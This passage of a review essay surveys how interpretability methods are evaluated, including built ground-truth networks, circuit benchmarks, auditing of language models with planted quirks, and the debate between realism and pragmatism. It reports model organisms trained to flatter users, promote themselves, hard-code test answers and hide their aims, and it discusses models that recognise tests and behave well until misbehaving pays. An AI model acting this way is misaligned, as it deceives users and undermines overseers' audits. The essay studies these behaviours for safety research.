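The bottom half has no effect on the network's output, but GradCAM gives it the same score as the top half. GradCAM still passes a randomisation test because its map depends on the weights. If the weight of the top half changes from 1 to −1, the average becomes −0.5, and the map goes blank because GradCAM sets negative scores to zero. The test misses GradCAM's error because it checks only that the weights affect the map, not how they affect it.

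A deletion test could reveal this error, since covering the bottom half leaves the output at exactly 1. A rule that regions with no influence must score zero could also reveal it. A related method, HiResCAM, satisfies that rule here by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as in the last column. But when a photograph has both floppy ears and a watermark, the same calculation gives zero for both cues in the dog network introduced at the beginning. The gradient for each cue is 1 − 1 = 0, although removing both cues together changes the output from 1 to 0.

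## Can networks be built whose correct explanation is known?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues could tell that GradCAM's maps were wrong because they had built the classifier themselves. Other researchers also build their own test cases. They design the data, the weights or one behaviour of a language model, then check whether explanation methods find what they put in. A behaviour planted in a large language model is the most realistic test case, but the researchers control much less of what happens inside the network.

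### Designing the data

The simplest approach is to invent a rule, label some data with it and train a network on the result. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues used a formula to accept or reject loan applicants based on their job, credit score and debts. They trained networks on the data, ran LIME on the networks, and compared LIME's scores with those calculated from the formula.

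That comparison assumes that the network follows the formula. Both networks were 100% accurate on the 54 applicants they were trained on, but there was no separate test set. LIME also queries the network about altered applicants, and the network may not follow the formula for them. If LIME's scores don't match the formula's, the cause could be either LIME or the network.

A trained network may ignore part of the pattern that designers planted in the data. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examines a test in which networks classify points in a graph, a set of points joined by links. The test's designers added small "houses", each a square with a triangle on top, and treated the whole house as the correct explanation. But the triangle or the square alone is enough to predict the correct class in nearly all cases. If a network uses only the triangle, an explanation that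 highlights only the triangle is correct but gets a lower score.

Careful dataset design can rule out some shortcuts. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All classes have the same mix of backgrounds, so the background can't help a network recognise the shape. The useful evidence must therefore be somewhere in the shape. But the reference explanation marks the whole shape, and a network might need only one corner to tell a square from a circle.

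### Asking the trained network

A reference can instead come from experiments on the trained network. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The available parts allow 2,592 combinations, but the beak, tail and wings alone allow 216, which is usually enough to tell 50 species apart. A network may therefore give the eyes and feet little weight when the bird is complete. To measure how much each part matters, Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time and recorded how far the network's output fell. Some of the training pictures also had parts missing, so removing a beak didn't produce a kind of image the network wasn't trained on, as covering part of a photograph with a grey patch would.

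Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this method to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They turned a bird into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre at each step, so removing a wing changes one stretch of the series. They tested nine attribution methods, though not all on every kind of data, and scored how well the attributions overlapped with the reference (1 is a perfect match).

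| Data | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | SHAP, 0.01 |
| Table with three features | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, and RISE hides random parts of the input and watches the output.)

The gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. In the table, features range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the reference measures how much the output changes when a feature goes down by one step. That is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients compared the input with zero, which is a different question. The label in this task depends on whether the following sum exceeds 0.6:

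0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2).

For the input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the two questions give opposite answers about x₁:

| Change to one feature | Fall in the sum for x₁ | For x₂ | For x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it by 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 0.0019 |
| Lower it to zero | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

As in the deletion test, the choice of intervention affects which method scores best. Integrated Gradients would probably have scored better against a reference that lowered features to zero.

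Removing one part at a time is also a choice, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which it may not do. If the tail and the beak are each enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them doesn't change the output, so both score zero, like the two cues in the dog photograph.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each artificial dataset with a handcrafted network, so the designers know the network's function exactly and avoid the uncertainty about what training has produced. Writing every weight by hand is impractical for larger networks, but a computer can write them.

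### Compiling a program into a transformer

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their examples, called frac_prevs, calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the text "xacx" it works like this:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
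| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the calculation, from the tokens to "is it an x?" to the fraction.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. For texts of up to three tokens, the fraction can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation into a network part. An MLP block checks for "x", and an attention head averages the results over the current and earlier positions.
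4. It assigns the parts to layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, so the first attention block and the last MLP block have nothing to do.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, which here has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the answer to "is it an x?" and the fraction.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting network has a known circuit of one MLP block and one attention head. But the network looks very different from a trained one, because most of its weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a direction. An interpretability method could do well on it just by looking for nonzero weights.

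Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural-looking networks to use the same circuits, and released 86 of them as *InterpBench*. Their training method relies on interchange interventions. For frac_prevs, it would work as follows:

- **Inside the circuit:** Run the new network on "xacx", but replace the activations of its MLP block with those for "acca", which contains no "x". The same swap in the compiled network makes every fraction 0, so training pushes the new network to output 0 as well.
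- **Outside the circuit:** Swap the activations of a spare attention head in the same way. The output should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and training penalises any change.
- **No swap:** Train the network to give the right answers in normal use.

An older version of the method had no penalty for spare parts, and these often affected the output. With the penalty, the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues studied most closely passed all the swaps on validation data. In the example they plot, the distribution of weights was also much closer to that of an ordinary trained network.

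### How well do tools recover the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues used these 16 networks to test methods that search for circuits. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask that switches parts off. If we pick one score from each method at random, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that researchers had found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two.

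Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly. A version based on Integrated Gradients did about as well as ACDC, although 16 networks are too few to show that the two are equally good. The plain version may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had kept training until the networks passed every swap.

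Finding a circuit does not explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used language models to explain the parts. The researchers annotated all 163 parts of 84 InterpBench circuits with a description and one of five role labels. In frac_prevs, for example, the MLP block is labeled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

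The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a part's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it. For frac_prevs, one agent noticed that the MLP block's activations differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and guessed that the block detects "x". It planned to test this by swapping the activations between "x" and other tokens, and the swap shifted the output as if the tokens themselves had changed.

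| Model behind the agent | Correct role labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct description of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role labels are the easiest part. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common label, would be right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed weaker tests, but 93% of its attempts succeeded. Newer models may well be better at both designing tests and running code.

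Naming the task correctly is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It described the task correctly for 77% of 31 circuits, the same rate as their own agent. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

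Khan and colleagues then tried a circuit with ten parts that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Nobody had built this circuit, so they determined the reference roles through their own experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight parts correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one, although Gemini had described the built circuits best. Gemini often described a part as a cause of the answer when the part's activations only correlated with the answer. Ten parts of one circuit are a small sample, but the benchmark ranking clearly didn't carry over to this circuit.

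### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Each InterpBench network does one small task. To test tools on something closer to a real assistant, researchers train a language model to have a known quirk and ask an investigator to find it. A tool counts as useful if the investigator succeeds more often with it than without it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering every user, subtle self-promotion, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Each behaviour comes in four variants, making 56 models, and their answers rarely reveal the behaviour when they are asked about it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded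 if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Investigator supplies the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
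| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools, which read or change activations, were useful for some models. For example, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for chat alone. But the best black-box tools found it in 15.

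The advantage of black-box tools depended on how a model had learned its behaviour, so these results don't show that the tools are better in general. The advantage was largest for models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. When such a model continues raw text, it may well produce more text like those documents, and the tool that has it do this had a success rate above 80%. The advantage was much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations. In the hardest group of models, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

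The scores also depend on how well the investigator uses a tool, so a tool can provide correct information and still get a low score. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had the text-continuation tool without the helper, it never used the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

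Another complication is that a model may reveal its quirk in conversation. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*, using 720 small models with hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. The investigator saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted further decisions.

Some of the models described their rule correctly, and asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For models that gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. (The logit lens translates the activations of a middle layer into the words they would predict if they came from the last layer.) Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which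 facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the text.

### What the scores are worth

A good score shows that a tool can find the kind of mechanism the builders put in. That is a reason to try the tool on natural networks, but not to trust its results there. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, so parts that are easy to separate in a network with one task may be hard to separate in a language model.

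Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. Training a network on a single quirk can leave traces in its activations, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for what seems out of place. Natural behaviours often depend on something in the prompt itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that three tools that had worked on planted behaviours did not help predict natural ones.

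Bad scores may be more informative if the built network is easier than a real one in every way that matters to the tool. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the circuit in a small network with one task won't find one in a large language model, and Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their simple rules. But a built network may not be easier in every way. The small gradients in InterpBench, for example, could make a gradient-based method fail only there. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because their networks have too few features for a meaningful result.

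Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that a sample of 80 Pando models had lost some of their general abilities. When they retrained these models with the same hidden rules but a different method, most of the lost ability returned. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most, so its failure in Pando may be partly due to this damage. The relationship was moderate, with changes in the models' quality explaining about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved.

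A method's failure is more convincing if it recurs in networks built in several ways, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models with different kinds of training. But a single failure refutes the claim that a method always works, even if the network is as artificial as the one on which GradCAM failed.

### Does a compiled network have only one description?

The original program may not be the only correct explanation of a compiled network, because different programs can produce the same network. For example, suppose one program checks whether each token is an "x", reverses the answer, and then averages the results. Another program checks directly whether each token is something other than "x", and then averages. Tracr merges consecutive operations on single tokens into one, so both programs should give the same weights, and nobody could tell from those weights which program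 the author had written.

The frac_prevs network also has more than one valid reading. We can say that it averages the answers to "is it an x?", or that it calculates the fraction of other tokens and subtracts it from 1. For "xacx", the fractions of other tokens are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives the same outputs as before. If we relabel the value 1 in the MLP block's output from "x" to "not another token", both readings also predict the result of every swap. Most people would call this one explanation in different words, but whoever builds a benchmark has to decide which wordings to accept. An agent that called the MLP block a "mapper", because it maps each token to 0 or 1, would arguably be right but would get no credit.

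In the trained InterpBench networks, even the boundary of the circuit is uncertain. Swapping the activations of parts outside the circuit, or replacing them with their averages, had little effect on the output, but setting them to zero changed it. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

Both results make sense if a spare part contributes the same amount for every input. Suppose a spare head always adds 5 and a later layer always subtracts 5. Swapping the head's activations between two inputs changes nothing, because both are 5, but setting them to zero makes the output wrong by 5. Whether the head belongs in the circuit depends on whether the explanation has to account for the effect of setting its activations to zero.

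## Must there be one correct explanation, or is a useful one enough?

Benchmark builders must decide which explanations of a compiled network to accept. Researchers who study trained networks face the same decision without a source program to consult. Realists think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that research should find it. Pluralists think that several explanations can be right, for different questions or at different levels of detail. Pragmatists call an explanation good if people can use it to predict and control the network.

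### The case for a single algorithm

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think a network that performs well on new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over learned representations. They call a researcher's explanation faithful if its value for each step closely matches the activations in the corresponding layer; matching only the network's outputs is not enough.

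Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about science. Satellite navigation relies on relativity, and its success would be an astonishing coincidence if the theory were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. Networks make accurate predictions about data they weren't trained on, so their internal computations probably reflect real structure in the data. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer and how they respond to interventions, it probably matches the network's computation. They also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique.

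Passing tests is a good reason to think that an explanation has got something right. It doesn't show that the explanation is unique, because a second one could pass the same tests, as many did in the exhaustive search of the XOR network.

One of their examples of a faithful explanation is the Clock account of modular addition, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute. The dispute favours realism in one respect, because measurements of the activations could count against the Clock account, and so there was a fact it could get wrong.

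A harder problem for realists is to say what "implements" means. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this to arguments by Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. Philosophers presumed that stricter causal requirements would solve this. But the theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that causal tests don't help if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. A realist therefore has to justify a limit on the maps before asking which algorithm a network runs.

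Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals, which brings them close to the pluralists. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

### Several accounts for several questions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues, by analogy with biology, against the idea that a network has a "One True Decomposition". A biologist explaining a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while one explaining the cell would describe the same firing as a mechanism of ion channels opening and closing. Neither account is more real, and which one matters depends on what the biologist wants to know.

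There may be no single correct set of features for a sparse autoencoder to find. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may have one feature for pets, where one with a larger dictionary has separate features for dogs and cats. Researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet, which assumes that a single true list exists. An engineer who wants to stop a model from discussing pets may prefer the smaller dictionary, while one who wants to know why the model confuses dogs with cats needs the larger one.

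If the right explanation depends on the question, it might seem that anything goes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that the choice of question is free but the answer is not. A researcher has to specify the queries an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over queries of D(network's answer, e's answer),

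and the best explanation is the one with the lowest error.

All three working circuits for the OR gate with duplicated units A and B have zero error if the queries cover only the gate's normal outputs. When two more queries are added, each forcing a different unit, the two smaller circuits each get one of the four queries wrong. Researchers can still choose queries that favour the explanation they prefer, so the paper asks them to report which queries they chose.

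Pluralism doesn't justify every disagreement between explanations, because some conflict even when they serve the same purpose. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the type of simplification fixed in their search and still found explanations that contradicted each other.

### Rival descriptions and real conflicts

Méloux and colleagues mention a case from physics in which two theories posit different things but make the same predictions. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian formulation, based on positions and velocities, and a Hamiltonian one, based on positions and momenta. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from rest, they look like this:

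| | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Central quantity | ½mv² − ½kx² | p²/(2m) + ½kx² |
| Equations of motion | rate of change of mv = −kx | rate of change of x = p/m; rate of change of p = −kx |
| Resulting acceleration | −kx/m | −kx/m |

The first quantity is a difference between two energies and the second is their sum, but both formulations predict that replacing the spring with one twice as stiff will make the weight oscillate √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast. No experiment on the weight can favour one formulation over the other. The two readings of the compiled frac_prevs network also make the same predictions, at least after relabelling.

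The explanations "the network relies on ears" and "the network relies on the watermark" conflict even if they predict the same outputs for every photograph in a collection. They give different predictions for what will happen if someone erases the watermark, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the pragmatist rule that two theories are equivalent if they agree on all predictions and all interventions, even if they otherwise describe the world differently. By this rule, the physicist can use either formulation, but the person with the photographs has to do an experiment. Many of the conflicting explanations in earlier sections are like the photographs case, so pragmatism gives no reason to ignore the conflict.

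### Good enough to use

Pragmatism has become a research strategy as well as a philosophical view. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now measures progress on proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that should resemble later safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to have more impact. Under this approach, as Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers needn't look inside the model if another method works better.

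An example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind proposal, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misaligned behaviour in one test, and 8% after researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations. The researchers did not need a full account of how the model detects tests to do this. But even a practical use like this one depends on some claim about the mechanism being true, because to interpret the 8%, one has to know that the subtraction removed the awareness and did not simply make the model behave worse.

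The pragmatic view also needs a standard for "useful". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that without one, supporters of this view can declare success on easy tasks. One demanding standard is counterfactual simulatability, under which an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

### Would this change your answer?

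In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues applied this standard to behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a user asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of mistake. The parameter names apparently caused the error, since only 1 of 30 responses contained it when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

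They collected such cases automatically, mostly from real conversations with chatbots:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. It edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

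Each experiment can be restated as a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigating model had selected them for testing. After further checks, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

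A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also call one tool that reads Gemma's activations, up to five times. The activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, the natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and the sparse autoencoder lists active features with labels. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

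| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could make more calls.

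The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch channel that the user hadn't named, and chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

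The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the predictor was given an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what was already clear from the conversation.

In this test, a tool gets no credit for a correct explanation that the predictor could have guessed without it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to use the tool, but a score of zero doesn't show that the tool's output is false. But easy guesses probably don't explain the whole result. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible, the tools still didn't help on the 933 claims the baseline was unsure about.

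Perhaps such tools are better at suggesting causes than at choosing between them. The researchers tested this on four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are few, but they suggest that the harder part is telling which guess is right.

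### Why test something anyone can look up?

Anybody who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and see what happens, so predicting the result has no practical value. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that people most need interpretability tools where no such check exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Since nobody knows the answer in those cases, nobody can tell how far to trust the tool. The best substitute is to test it on questions of the same form, about why a model did something odd, with answers that researchers can check. If a tool fails on these, there is little reason to trust it on the harder ones.

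The argument's strength depends on how closely questions about prompt changes resemble questions about hidden awareness. Changing a prompt tests which part of the input mattered, while hidden awareness is an internal state. Karvonen and colleagues point out that many of their cases depend on how the model interpreted its input, which is at least partly internal. They also barred the predictor from intervening on the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against circuit methods that rely on interventions.

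Usefulness also depends on the user. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five predictors of varying ability. The explanations helped the weaker predictors but, being confident, specific and often wrong, misled the stronger ones. A pragmatist who judges an explanation only by whether it improves predictions would have to call the same explanation good for one predictor and bad for another.

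### Measuring the benefit on a task

Explanations have many uses besides predicting outputs. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call for testing each explanation on the specific task it is meant to support, such as finding a bug or auditing a decision. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences. By that classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% included a study with users. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, but about three quarters said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. People who find explanations helpful may have been more likely to respond, and feeling helped is weak evidence of better decisions.

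Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to measure whether people perform better with an explanation, rather than whether they find it satisfying. For example, a heat map might correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist has already found, and so add nothing to the diagnosis. Since studies with people are expensive, they suggest using automatic scores instead, but only after showing that higher scores correlate with better performance on the task. Under this approach, a score for stability or simplicity is a hypothesis about what helps people do the task.

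*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging research by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field. Some researchers think such demands come too early. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks whether Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. Both proposals leave room for basic research, and Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help users.

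An explanation can improve users' performance without being true. For example, a tool that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong would show users when not to rely on the output, even if punctuation had no effect on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases, but make an exception for users who only need to know whether to rely on an output.

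### The cases nobody tested

The main objection to judging explanations by their predictions is that the tests may miss the cases that matter most. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in 100,000, and an explanation leaves out whatever triggers this. In a test on 1,000 random inputs, the explanation has a 99% chance of a perfect score. The test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including one that triggers the behavior. If the model received a million requests a day, it would behave dangerously about ten times a day.

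Karvonen and colleagues don't address such cases. They included a behaviour only if it occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, because they couldn't measure rarer ones reliably with 30 samples. They hope to extend the method to less frequent behaviours, which would require many more responses per edit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the problem is a reason to study mechanisms. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so an explanation based on behaviour must either leave some out or group them together, and either way it may fail in unfamiliar situations. They add that a model with aims of its own might behave well until misbehaving served those aims, so its past behaviour would be misleading evidence. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, likewise hope that fully understanding a model's weaknesses would reveal problems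 before they occur. They say this depends on claims being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

Pragmatists can reply that an account of the mechanism has the same weakness. Researchers also test it on a limited number of inputs and interventions, so they can miss a backup route that only a rare input activates. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, and expects no single approach to guarantee safety. If Nanda is right, the lack of a guarantee isn't a reason to prefer realism.

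Another reply is to choose the tests better. The pragmatic view doesn't require random inputs, so an evaluator can give extra weight to dangerous situations or search for inputs that break the explanation. This helps with dangers someone has thought of. But *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the DeepMind team's approach, objects that the team never explained how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal.

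A good explanation can also suggest what to test. The idea that parameter names had misled Gemma led the investigating model to try "upper" and "lower", and the mistake appeared in 57% of responses with those names. Random changes to the code would probably not have included that pair. However, the investigation began with a mistake that Gemma was already making most of the time. If a trigger has never fired, an investigator has no behaviour to explain, and finding the trigger in advance would take a lucky guess or a way to recognise it inside the network.
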